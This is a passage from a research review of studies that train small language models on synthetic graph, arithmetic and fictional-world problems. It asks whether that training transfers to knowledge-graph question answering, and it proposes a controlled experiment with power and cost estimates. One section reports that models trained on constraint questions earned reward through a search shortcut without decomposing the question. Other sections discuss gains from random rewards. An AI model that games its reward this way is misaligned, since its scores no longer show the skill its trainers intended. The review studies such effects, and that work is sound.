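The remaining explanation is that an integer usually identified a node in training, so the model may have become confused when 1800 was the length of a wheelbase. The calculated scores partly support this. With plain triples, which have no node numbers, graph training lowered numeric accuracy from 79.9% to 70.5%, as one would expect if the model had learned to treat integers as nodes. But the untrained model scored only 62.7% on numeric questions in the converted format, so the format itself also causes errors. Training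 on 30 examples was enough to bring numeric accuracy back to about 80%.

Shirai and colleagues conclude that the training generalizes to new graph structures and tasks, with "some generalization" to KGQA because the LoRA model beat the untrained model on non-numeric questions. The evidence for new structures is strong, but on the non-numeric KGQA questions the LoRA model without examples scored 64.1%, only four more correct answers than the majority baseline. Shirai and colleagues also suggest teaching a model to recognize when a problem is a graph task and then hand the search to a tool.

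### What could have caused the non-numeric gain

Even if the gain of 29 non-numeric questions is real, it may not come from reachability training. Graph training also gave the model practice in reading numbered graphs, matching names to numbers, listing a node's edges and ending with an answer in the right place. Answering a converted Wikidata question uses all of these skills and seldom needs a search of more than one hop. The degree problems alone could have taught most of these skills. For example, the solution for "eulogy" finds the node's number and lists its outgoing edges, which is almost the whole procedure for checking the wheelbase of the LuAZ-967. No model trained on the degree problems without the reachability problems, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

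The effect of training on 30 examples with plain triples is also unknown, because Shirai and colleagues report results after that training only for the converted format. The untrained model scored 50.7% in the converted format and 70.7% with plain triples. If the examples had added a fifth as many right answers with plain triples as they did in the converted format, Phi-4-mini would have matched the best score of 74.7% without any graph training.

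## What training on other synthetic tasks has transferred

Shirai and colleagues tested only supervised training, with one small model and one kind of synthetic data. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tried other combinations. Two trained models on unlabelled graphs. The models got better at graph problems, but in the one study that checked, they did not get reliably better at questions that require several facts. The other two used fictional worlds in which named relations, such as "friend" and "sister", connect the people. Those models got much better at answering questions about real texts. The relation names are a plausible reason for the difference, but the tests and the amount of training also differed.

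### A thousand problems about paths

In *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary programs can already find shortest paths, so training a language model on such problems is worthwhile only if it improves something else. They used 500 problems about whether two nodes are connected and 500 about the shortest path between two nodes. Some edges had weights, but none had relation names.

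They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on worked solutions, with reinforcement learning, or with both in turn. Their main reinforcement learning method, which the other three studies also used, is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It compares a group of attempts at the same problem. If attempt *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ, training encourages or discourages it according to its advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

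Suppose two of eight attempts are right and a right answer earns 1 point. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Zhang and colleagues tried two reward schemes, one that scored only the final answer and one that also scored the written steps, deducting 2 points for an invented edge or weight. On new graph problems, supervised training raised Qwen's accuracy from 36% to 70%, and reinforcement learning alone raised it to 95%.

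They then gave the models eight tests that contained no explicit graphs. These are Qwen's scores:

| Test | Untrained | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning, steps checked | Reinforcement learning, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA: yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 70.2% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 71.7% |
| Knowledge Crosswords: fill in missing entities | 50.4% | 26.8% | 49.2% | 52.3% |
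| WikiDYK: judge a statement true or false | 43.1% | 53.1% | 48.6% | 37.4% |
| WikiDYK: answer an open question | 6.7% | 6.9% | 6.5% | 5.6% |
| ExplaGraphs: do two statements agree? | 82.9% | 66.8% | 87.0% | 83.1% |
| Proscript: put everyday steps in order | 59.2% | 48.8% | 60.5% | 52.1% |
| Blocksworld: write a plan | 11.4% | 22.6% | 10.4% | 14.0% |
| Blocksworld: check a plan | 45.0% | 70.6% | 40.8% | 48.2% |

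Knowledge Crosswords is the closest of these to KGQA. In one item, blank 1 acted in *The Man Who Cried*, blank 2 acted in both that film and *Casper*, and Rose McGowan acted in blank 3. The correct option is John Turturro for blank 1, Christina Ricci for blank 2 and *Monkeybone* for blank 3. Each item has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Supervised training on graphs lowered Qwen's score almost to that level and Llama's from 50.8% to 29.6%. After reinforcement learning alone, both models stayed within two percentage points of their original scores.

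However, the prompt contained no facts about who had acted in what. The models had to know these already, and practice at finding paths can't teach them. Zhang and colleagues checked this knowledge by filling in the right answers and asking about each fact separately. The untrained Qwen had chosen the right option for half of the questions, but it confirmed all of the facts for only 1.2% of them. In one case, it denied that Christina Ricci was in *The Man Who Cried* but still picked the option with her name. Zhang and colleagues suspect hallucination or some unexplained route to the answer. The model may also have worked by elimination, since knowing one or two of the facts may be enough to rule out three options.

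StrategyQA's questions, such as whether one could make the "holy trinity" of cooking without celery, also came without facts. The lack of improvement on these two tests is therefore weak evidence about a test whose prompt includes the necessary triples.

### How a falling score became an average gain of 36.5%

Zhang and colleagues report average gains that look much better than these scores. For each test, they divide the change in score by the untrained model's score, then average the eight results, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the average.

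The clearest case is Llama after supervised training followed by reinforcement learning with checked steps. Its reported average relative gain across eight tests is 36.5%. Its score on Blocksworld planning rose from 7.4% to 37.0%, a relative gain of 400%, which alone adds 50 percentage points to that average. The relative changes on the other seven tests average −15.5%. Llama's mean score across the eight tests fell from 45.3% to 40.7%.

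The same happened to Qwen after supervised training. Its reported average relative gain is 10.6%, but its mean score fell from 46.1% to 44.6%. Most of the relative gain came from the two Blocksworld tests.

Blocksworld is still the best argument for this kind of training. The model has to move blocks into a given arrangement, one legal move at a time. If each arrangement is a node and each legal move is an edge, a plan is a path through the graph. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training transfers best when the new task has a similar structure to the training problems. Planning is more similar to them in structure than recalling facts about actors is.

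The planning gain still needs to be checked with a simulator. According to the prompts that Zhang and colleagues published, another language model judged whether each plan was valid, and it may have made mistakes. The Llama model that improved so much at writing plans also got worse at checking them, with its score falling from 56.2% to 38.0%.

The true-or-false scores are also hard to interpret. Llama rose from 29.7% to 59.3% on the WikiDYK statements after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer. One statement is that men wrote most Japanese girls' comics until the 1970s, which no graph problem could have taught the model. Because the starting score was far below the 50% expected from guessing, some of the rise may again come from learning the answer format.

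Zhang and colleagues also tested whether graph practice adds anything once a model has seen real examples. They trained Qwen on 300 questions, 50 from each of six tests, and its Knowledge Crosswords score rose to 57.9%. Reinforcement learning on graph problems then lowered the score to 44.9%. With 1,000 real examples from each test, the score went from 78.5% before graph practice to 79.1% after it. Graph practice raised the score in six of 18 such comparisons, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

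As in Shirai and colleagues' experiment, a few dozen examples of the real task were useful, but here adding graph practice to them did not help.

### Fifty graph tasks instead of two

Two kinds of problem may be too few to teach a general skill. In *G1*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100,000 problems of 50 kinds, from counting nodes to finding the shortest tour of a graph. They took graphs of 5 to 35 nodes from real networks but wrote the edges as pairs of numbers, such as (1, 2) and (2, 3), without relation names. Herbst and colleagues later measured how sensitive these models are to text format.

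Training started from Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the models went through a short warm-up on about 4,500 correct solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter model. This helped with the hardest tasks, where an untrained model's attempts often all fail and GRPO provides no training signal.

Average accuracy on new problems of the same 50 kinds rose from 32.1% to 66.2% for the 7B model and from 22.7% to 59.8% for the 3B model. A Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters scored 47.2% without this training. Before training, the 3B model often tried to find shortest paths with Dijkstra's algorithm, which requires keeping track of distances, and made mistakes. Afterwards, it mostly used breadth-first search.

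The main evidence for transfer comes from the Cora and PubMed collections. The models sorted papers by subject, as in Finkelshtein and colleagues' tests, and also predicted whether two papers were linked by a citation:

| Test | 3B untrained | 3B after warm-up | 3B fully trained | 7B untrained | 7B after warm-up | 7B fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, Cora | 70.8% | 76.0% | 77.3% | 79.3% | 73.2% | 79.2% |
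| Subject, PubMed | 75.1% | 81.5% | 83.9% | 85.4% | 83.3% | 86.2% |
| Link, Cora | 62.2% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 88.0% |
| Link, PubMed | 58.4% | 71.5% | 69.8% | 88.7% | 68.1% | 91.9% |

The 3B model improved on all four tests, by 11 points on average. Nearly nine tenths of that gain came during the warm-up, so it may come from imitating a larger model's careful solutions rather than from the long training on graphs that followed. For the 7B model, the warm-up lowered every score and reinforcement learning brought them back up. After both stages, the 7B model was clearly better than before training only on links in PubMed.

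Guo and colleagues did not test G1 on KGQA. Their other tests were two collections of graph problems, GraphWiz and GraphArena, two sets of mathematics problems, and a general knowledge exam. GraphArena takes some of its graphs from knowledge graphs, but its tasks are graph problems such as finding common neighbours or the distance between two nodes. The 7B model's average on GraphArena rose from 28.8% to 41.1%.

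On Guo and colleagues' own shortest-path problems, the model doubled its score from 35% to 70%. But on GraphArena's shortest-distance task, its accuracy fell from 70% to 62% on the easy problems and from 44% to 35% on the hard ones, a drop small enough to be chance. GraphArena names its nodes and describes them as part of a real situation, and the improvement apparently did not carry over to problems written this way.

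G1's training did little harm to the models' other abilities. The fully trained 7B model gained 1.2 to 2.8 points on mathematics and general knowledge, while the 3B model lost up to 2.7 points. Guo and colleagues argue that varied problems and reinforcement learning can make a model better at graphs without making it worse at everything else. The results support that claim for the 7B model, but they don't show whether it can answer knowledge graph questions, such as one about Marie Curie.

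### Fictional people with friends and sisters

Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used training data that looks much more like a knowledge graph. Their main source was PhantomWiki, a program that generates a small world of fictional people, connects them through family and friendship, and uses a template to produce a short article about each person. It also generates questions and computes the answers.

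A world might include these facts, which the articles state in sentences:

```
(Alice, parent, Omar)
(Omar, friend, Ines)
(Omar, sister, Ruth)
(Ines, sister, Mina)
```

The answer to "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?" is Mina. To find it, the model must go from Alice to her parent, Omar, and then follow the "friend" relation from Omar, not "sister". Problems about unlabelled graphs never require choosing a relation by its label.

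Kabra and colleagues generated 34 worlds, trained on 10,000 questions from 31 of them and kept the other three for testing. Each training prompt contained all 25 articles about one world, and the questions required one to nine hops. GRPO rewarded only the final answer, scored by F1 because a question could have several correct answers.

They trained four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and tested them on 500 questions from each of five sets: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue, CofCA and SynthWorlds-RM. The prompts included the passages needed for the answer along with irrelevant ones. After training on PhantomWiki, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved its F1 by 56% to 131%, depending on the test. These are relative gains too, but tiny starting scores don't fully explain them. The untrained model had an F1 of 0.36 on HotpotQA, so even a 56% gain there would add 0.20.

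Training on invented people could not have taught the models useful facts about the real world. The models also improved on new fictional worlds and on questions with more hops than any in training. As training progressed, Qwen3-0.6B's written reasoning on MuSiQue and CofCA contained more of the correct intermediate answers, which suggests it was combining facts better rather than just guessing better.

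As a control, Kabra and colleagues also trained models with a reward only for putting an answer between the right tags. This alone raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's F1 on HotpotQA from 0.02 to 0.43, without any reward for correct answers. It barely changed Qwen3-0.6B's F1, which went from 0.36 to 0.38.

Much of Qwen3-1.7B's gain on HotpotQA could have come from the format. Format training raised its F1 from 0.59 to 0.64, while full training on arithmetic problems raised it to 0.67. Kabra and colleagues' conclusion that all of the Qwen3 models' gains came from learning to combine facts is therefore too strong for this model.

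### Arithmetic and liars helped too

PhantomWiki was one of four training sets in the study. The others were:

- **GSM-∞**, which has word problems with 2 to 20 arithmetic operations.
- **Family Relationships**, which has puzzles about how two people in a family tree are related.
- **Knights and Knaves**, which has puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth.

Training on any of the four synthetic tasks improved models' performance on the real questions. For example, training on arithmetic raised Qwen3-0.6B's F1 on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.48, about 0.10 more than format training did.

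This casts some doubt on the idea that named relations explain the transfer, because a puzzle about liars has no chain of relations such as "friend" and "sister" to follow. Reinforcement learning on almost any multi-step problem may teach a small model to write down intermediate results and keep going until it has an answer. If so, unlabelled graphs could provide the same practice.

The training method made a clear difference. Kabra and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on GSM-∞ with supervised training on its worked solutions:

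| Model | Training | GSM-∞ accuracy | HotpotQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 2.4% | 0.357 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Supervised | 77.4% | 0.400 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 0.479 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 13.5% | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Supervised | 77.4% | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reinforcement learning | 85.3% | 0.666 |

The smaller model scored higher on arithmetic after supervised training but higher on real questions after reinforcement learning, so a high score on the training task is a poor guide to transfer.

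### Searching a fictional world

In the tests so far, the prompt contained either all the relevant text or none of it. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) gave models only the question and a search tool. The training world had 1,000 fictional people, and about 55,000 questions required chains of up to seven hops. Each search returned three articles, and the model could search again before answering.

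The study used four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, including a version of Phi-4-mini, the model that Shirai and colleagues trained. The real-world tests also required searching. SynthWorlds-RM and SynthWorlds-SM are Gu and colleagues' matching sets with real and invented names, and FRAMES has questions that need up to 15 hops. The table gives F1, out of 100, before and after training:

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-4-mini |
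|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.1 → 60.9 | 44.2 → 64.1 | 16.8 → 55.8 | 36.1 → 47.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 30.3 → 56.4 | 29.1 → 66.7 | 11.5 → 37.5 | 21.8 → 42.3 |
| MuSiQue | 21.9 → 39.4 | 24.5 → 44.7 | 9.4 → 35.9 | 17.9 → 27.2 |
| SynthWorlds-RM (real names) | 17.7 → 34.6 | 23.6 → 39.1 | 8.6 → 30.8 | 17.3 → 26.7 |
| SynthWorlds-SM (invented names) | 9.9 → 34.2 | 15.6 → 40.6 | 3.8 → 27.0 | 10.3 → 18.3 |
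| FRAMES | 12.6 → 27.4 | 16.2 → 35.4 | 6.8 → 23.4 | 14.1 → 21.6 |

All 24 scores rose by much more than their standard errors. Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to use the search tool and the answer tags, especially for Llama, which started with very low scores.

Kabra and colleagues also trained models on 55,000 real questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. These models practised with the same tool and answer format as those trained on synthetic data, which makes the comparison useful. With Qwen2.5-3B, the real questions led to a higher average F1 on the three older tests, 56.7 against 52.2. That is unsurprising, since those tests use the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the real training questions.

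Training on a fictional world of invented people led to better scores overall on the three newer tests than training on real questions. In one pair of training runs, its lead was largest on SynthWorlds-SM, where familiar names could not help (34.8 to 25.1). It also led on FRAMES (27.6 to 21.3), but training on real questions scored slightly higher on SynthWorlds-RM (37.6 to 35.9).

Training on fictional data removed the advantage of real names for the two Qwen models, a result Kabra and colleagues emphasize, but not for Phi-4-mini or Llama. Qwen2.5-3B's scores on the real and invented versions of SynthWorlds were 8 points apart before training and almost equal afterwards. Phi-4-mini's gap grew from 7.0 to 8.4 points, and Llama's shrank only from 4.8 to 3.8.

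After training, the number of searches the Qwen models made rose roughly linearly with the number of hops in the question. Llama's rose only up to a point, and Phi-4-mini's did not rise with hops. Phi-4-mini also generally improved least, so the benefit seems to depend on whether a model learns to search for each step.

### Chains, comparisons and constraints

*PhantomEnvironments* also tested which kind of training question matters, using Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. All of the models trained on the same kind of fictional articles, with one of three sets of questions:

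| Training questions | Example |
|---|---|
| Chains of hops only | Who is the friend of the parent of Alice? |
| Half chains, half comparisons | Who is older, the friend of the parent of Alice or the sister of Bob? |
| Half with at most one constraint, half with two or three | Who is the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice? |

Training on chains alone transferred at least as well overall as training on either mixture. Training on comparisons helped with real comparison questions, and the effect was largest for Llama, which had started out weak on that type in CofCA. For other questions, chains remained the best training data.

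Training on the constraint questions hurt performance. A detail such as an unusual hobby may appear in only a few articles, so a model could often find the right article immediately by searching for the whole question. It earned the reward without breaking the question into steps, and then did worse on real questions where this shortcut failed.

This result does not show that practice with constraints would be bad for KGQA. If the triples are already in the prompt, the model has no search tool to exploit, and questions such as whether Pope Paul VI worked in both Rome and Munich require combining constraints. The mixtures may also have helped less because only half of their questions were plain chains.

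Every version of the experiment used named relations, so the finding that chains account for most of the transfer doesn't show how much comes from learning to follow a chain and how much from learning to choose the right relation at each step. Separating the two would require a version of the same world with unlabelled relations.

### Whether the relation names made the difference

Two of the studies happen to share a starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a training algorithm, GRPO. That makes them the closest available comparison between unlabelled and labelled data:

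| | Zhang and colleagues | *PhantomEnvironments* |
|---|---|---|
| Relation names in training | No | Yes |
| Training problems | 1,000, repeated eight times | About 55,000, each used once |
| Source of facts in training | A graph described in the prompt | Articles that the model had to find |
| Source of facts in the question tests | The model's memory | Passages that the model could search |
| Result | No clear gain on StrategyQA or Knowledge Crosswords | Gains of 15 to 38 points on six tests |

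The contrast is large, but the relation names are only one of the differences, and the source of facts in the tests may matter more. A model that doesn't know who acted in *Casper* will fail a question about it however well it follows chains, while a model with a search tool can look it up. *PhantomEnvironments* also trained models on the activity its tests required, whereas Zhang and colleagues' models had no comparable practice.

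There is still good reason to expect labels to help, because a model trained on PhantomWiki has to match the words of a question to the relations in the text, and KGQA requires the same step. Two of the real tests, 2WikiMultihopQA and SynthWorlds, use chains of facts from Wikidata, so the training did transfer to questions built from knowledge-graph facts. But the models read those facts as sentences, which give more context than a triple such as (Ada, works in, Berlin). Neither fictional-world study tested models on lists of triples or on boolean questions from LC-QuAD 2.0.

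The training method also complicates the comparison with Shirai and colleagues. Supervised training on synthetic problems lowered scores on Knowledge Crosswords, and it lowered the scores of G1's 7B model on citation networks until reinforcement learning restored them. Supervised training on arithmetic transferred little or not at all. Shirai and colleagues also used supervised training, so either the training method or the missing relation names could have caused Phi-4-mini's drop on plain triples.

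## Designing a transfer experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies trained the same model on the same graphs with and without relation names, so a gain in any of them has several possible causes. A better experiment would include a comparison to rule out each cause.

### What else could produce a gain

Suppose a small model answers 70% of boolean questions correctly before training on graph problems and 74% afterwards. Better search is one possible reason. These are the main alternatives:

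| Other explanation | Comparison that would rule it out |
|---|---|
| The model learned to finish with a readable answer | After the written reasoning, make every model choose between "true" and "false", and take the word it gives the higher probability |
| It now leans towards "true" or "false" | Ask the questions in label-swapped pairs, and count a pair only if both answers are right |
| It writes longer reasoning | Retest all models with the same token limit, and compare with a model trained on equally long problems that involve no paths |
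| The few target examples did the work | Give the same examples to a copy without graph training |
| Any practice at multi-step problems helps | Train a copy on the same number of non-graph problems |
| Reinforcement learning helps whatever it rewards | Train a copy on the same graph problems with random rewards |

Under this scoring, a model that ignores relation names gets 0% of the swapped pairs, or 25% if it guesses at random.

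Neither Shirai and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared graph problems with other kinds of synthetic problem. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra and colleagues included both that comparison and a control rewarded only for format, but the format reward lowered one model's F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA from 0.66 to 0.48. Comparing only with that control would have exaggerated any gain from the real training, so the results should also include the untrained model's score.

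### Gains from random rewards

There is good evidence for the last explanation in the table, even though it sounds unlikely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

"Spurious Rewards" attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping, a rule in the GRPO training algorithm that limits how much one update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards may therefore strengthen habits that the model already has. For example, Qwen already reasoned in program code, without running it, in 65% of its responses, and this share rose to over 90%. Random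 rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

Other researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had seen the test problems in training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards. On newly generated calculation problems, only correct rewards gave Qwen steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours the memorization explanation and looks for the mechanism inside the model.

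Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models, which memorization by Qwen can't explain. They calculated that clipping is too weak to teach a model anything useful. They propose instead that a stronger model writes fewer wrong responses, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes.

The most recent study, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, this time in OLMo 2. In one experiment, they replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The model started at 20.5% on real problems, and the best of 32 training runs reached 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run ever scored above 23%. (They call a model's potential to improve in this way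 its "reachability", which has nothing to do with paths in a graph.)

*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open. A KGQA experiment needs the control even if it doesn't settle the question. Each graph problem comes with instructions to read a list of facts, reason in steps and give an answer, and those instructions alone might bring out an ability the model already had. For supervised training, a similar control would be to pair each problem with the worked solution to a different problem. The model would then practise the format and length of the solutions without learning to search.

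### The training arms

An arm is one version of the training. The most important comparison is between two arms that use the same graphs, one with relation names and one without. Writing both as triples keeps the format the same:

```
Unlabelled graph
(Ada, linked to, Lyon)      (Lyon, linked to, France)
(Ada, linked to, Berlin)    (Berlin, linked to, Germany)
Do the links lead from Ada to Germany?    true

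Labelled graph
(Ada, born in, Lyon)        (Lyon, country, France)
(Ada, works in, Berlin)     (Berlin, country, Germany)
Was Ada born in Germany?                  false
```

The single relation "linked to" carries no information, but it avoids the fused nodes that broke paths in Shirai and colleagues' converted graphs. The two arms should match in the number of hops and the share of true answers. Training in the labelled arm should hold back some of the available relation names, so that the test can include names not used in training.

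The non-graph arm needs problems that take several steps but involve no path. Arithmetic word problems may not be suitable. GSM-∞, one of the sets that Kabra and colleagues used, builds each problem from a graph of calculations that depend on one another, so solving it resembles following a path. A price list is safer:

```
(bolt, price, 4)    (hinge, price, 9)    (lamp, price, 31)
Do three bolts and a hinge cost 21?       true
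```

This task gives practice in finding the right line, combining values and ending with "true" or "false". Longer lists and shopping baskets can make the reasoning as long as it is in the graph problems.

The full set of arms would be:

- **No training**.
- **Price lists**, with rewards for correct answers.
- **Unlabelled graphs**, with rewards for correct answers.
- **Labelled graphs**, with rewards for correct answers.
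- **Unlabelled graphs with random rewards**.

Every trained arm would use 10,000 problems and the same number of updates. After testing each model, the researchers would train it on 30 real KGQA questions and test it again. The target-examples-only arm is the model trained on just those 30 questions. Each training run should draw its own 30, because a set that small can be unusually helpful or unhelpful by chance.

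The untrained model should also be tested with a good prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original when the original's prompt includes a few worked examples, which are easy to add.

### The test questions

A program can generate the main test from Wikidata subgraphs, which makes every label correct for the facts in the prompt. It would vary these factors:

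| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Number of hops | One, two and four |
| Kind of false question | Ordinary, where no path joins the two entities; or label-swapped, where a path exists but has the wrong relations |
| Two conditions | "Was Ada born in Lyon, and does she work in Berlin?" |
| Comparison | "Was Ada born after Ben?", with years of birth and years of graduation in the graph |
| Absence | "Was Ada born in a city where she does not work?", with a statement that the list of facts is complete |
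| Names | Real and invented versions of every question |

The last three kinds of question can form label-swapped pairs too. For the comparison question, the program would swap "year of birth" and "year of graduation". Using one generator for all the questions avoids the problem in Canedo's study, where the short questions came from one benchmark and the long ones from another.

The questions must leave room for improvement. If the untrained model already gets 98% of one-hop questions right, gains will appear to grow with the number of hops, whatever the model learned. Experimenters can prevent this by running a pilot test and adding irrelevant triples until the untrained model scores 60% to 80% on each kind of question.

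Generated questions have simple wording, so a second test should use boolean questions from LC-QuAD 2.0 with hand-checked labels. A gain that appears only on the generated questions would not show that the training helps with questions people write.

### What each explanation predicts

| What the model learned | One-hop swapped pairs | Ordinary questions as hops increase | Arms that improve |
|---|---|---|---|
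| To search | No gain | Gain grows | Unlabelled and labelled graphs |
| To use relations | Clear gain | Gain at every length | Labelled graphs |
| The answer format | Same gain as elsewhere | Same gain at every length | All trained arms, until every model has to choose "true" or "false" |
| To favour one answer | No gain | True questions improve and false ones get worse, or the reverse | Any |
| To write more | Little gain | Gain grows | All arms that lengthen the reasoning, until the token limits are equal |
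| Nothing specific to the problems | Any pattern | Any pattern | Random rewards as well |

A gain that grows with the number of hops could come from transferred search or from longer reasoning. To show that search has transferred, the unlabelled arm must also beat the price-list and random-reward arms. The prediction for format holds only if unreadable answers were equally common on every kind of question before training.

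Training on unlabelled graphs could even lower scores on swapped pairs, by teaching a model to answer "true" whenever it finds a path. This might partly explain why Shirai and colleagues' graph training lowered scores on plain triples.

Learning to search should not help a model answer comparison questions, but it could help with questions about absence, because reachability training involves checking every possibility before answering "no". If the model improves on questions with real names but not on those with invented names, it has probably become better at recalling facts rather than reading them.

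### How many questions the test needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting a gain that really exists. The usual target is 80%, with a two-sided significance threshold of 0.05. If the researchers treat the two scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ as independent, each arm needs this many questions:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a rise from 70% to 74%:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1924) / 0.04² ≈ 1,970

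That is about four times the 475 questions that Shirai and colleagues used. With 475, the chance of detecting a real four-point gain is only about 28%. Zhang and colleagues also used an unpaired test, with 1,000 questions per dataset. Near 70% accuracy, that test has 80% power only for gains of at least 5.6 points.

A paired comparison depends on *d*, the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right:

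*n* ≈ 7.85 × *d* / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

| Questions that only one model gets right | Questions needed to detect a four-point gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 490 |
| 20% | 980 |
| 30% | 1,470 |
| 40% | 1,960 |

In the last row, pairing no longer helps because the models' mistakes are unrelated. Two such models scoring 70% and 74% would differ on about 40% of questions. A model and its trained copy usually make many of the same mistakes, so 20% is a reasonable guess for planning, which a pilot can replace with a measured rate.

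Wrong labels increase the number of questions the test needs. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a gain of 4 points shrinks to 3.2, and the required number rises from 980 to about 1,530.

The predictions also require comparing gains, such as the gain at four hops with the gain at one. Because both gains are uncertain, detecting a 10-point difference between them with *d* at 20% takes 2 × 7.85 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 314 items in each group. A swapped pair counts as one item because its two questions are not independent. With 320 items for every combination of factors, the generated test would have about 9,600 questions.

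### Repeated runs and different models

Adding test questions can't correct for luck in training. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues started 16 training runs with random rewards from the same model, which scored 13.5%. The best run ended at 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, so reporting only the best run would have been badly misleading.

Suppose the final scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Comparing one run from each arm then has a standard error of 2.8 points from random variation between runs alone, so a four-point gain could easily be chance. Eight runs per arm reduce this to 1.0. A test with 2,000 questions and *d* at 20% adds at most another 1.0, for a total of √(1.0² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.4 points, which is just low enough to detect a four-point gain with about 80% power. If only 1,000 LC-QuAD 2.0 questions pass the label check, the same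 eight runs could detect a gain of about five points.

The researchers also need a rule for failed runs before they start. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra and colleagues used two runs per setting, and a few became unstable, often about halfway through. For those runs, they reported the earlier checkpoint that had done best on held-out questions. This is reasonable if the same rule applies to every arm, but applying it only to runs with disappointing scores would bias the results.

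The experiment must include several model families because random rewards affect them very differently. Phi-4-mini would allow a comparison with Shirai and colleagues' results, and Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B are similar in size. The main result should be the average difference between the unlabelled and price-list arms across all three, with each family's result alongside it. If only Qwen improves, the finding would not extend to the other families.

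Another baseline gives the untrained model the same triples and lets it write and run a program to answer the question. Swapped pairs remain a fair test, because the model still has to name the right relations in its program. If this baseline scores 95% and the best trained model scores 74%, the training has little practical use.

### What a null result would mean

Suppose the unlabelled arm scores the same as the price-list arm. With a standard error of 1.4 points, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −2.8 to +2.8, so the experiment would rule out an average benefit of more than about three points for these models and questions. An average benefit of one point would still be possible, as would a larger benefit on questions with many hops.

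The null result would count only if the trained models could search new unlabelled graphs written as triples, with an accuracy of perhaps 95%, because otherwise they would have no skill to transfer. The untrained models must also have made mistakes that better search could fix, which the four-hop questions should reveal.

Results from the labelled arm would help explain the null result. If that arm improved on swapped pairs and the unlabelled arm did not, search practice probably failed to transfer because the relation names were missing. If neither arm beat training on the price lists, graph practice of either kind would have no advantage over other multi-step problems. If 30 real examples raised the untrained model's score as high as any other arm's, the synthetic problems would be unnecessary for this purpose.

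### What the experiment would cost

Running each of the four trained arms eight times in each of three model families takes 96 long training runs. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems took about 20 to 100 H100 GPU-hours per run for models with up to 4 billion parameters. Models that wrote long reasoning were at the upper end. At those rates, the 96 runs would take about 1,900 to 9,600 GPU-hours, or roughly $6,000 to $29,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour.

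Testing would also require generating about 2.3 million responses, since each of 219 models, counting the versions with and without the 30 examples, would answer 9,600 generated questions and 1,000 from LC-QuAD 2.0. Checking the LC-QuAD labels would take about 67 person-hours if two people each spent two minutes on every question. Repeating the three correctly rewarded arms with supervised training on Phi-4-mini, to match Shirai and colleagues' method, would add 24 runs, each small enough for a single 80 GB chip.

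Researchers could use much less compute by starting with Phi-4-mini alone, which needs 32 of the long runs. Even before that, Shirai and colleagues could test their existing models on a few hundred one-hop swapped pairs, with no new training. This would show whether graph training had made those models better or worse at reading relations.
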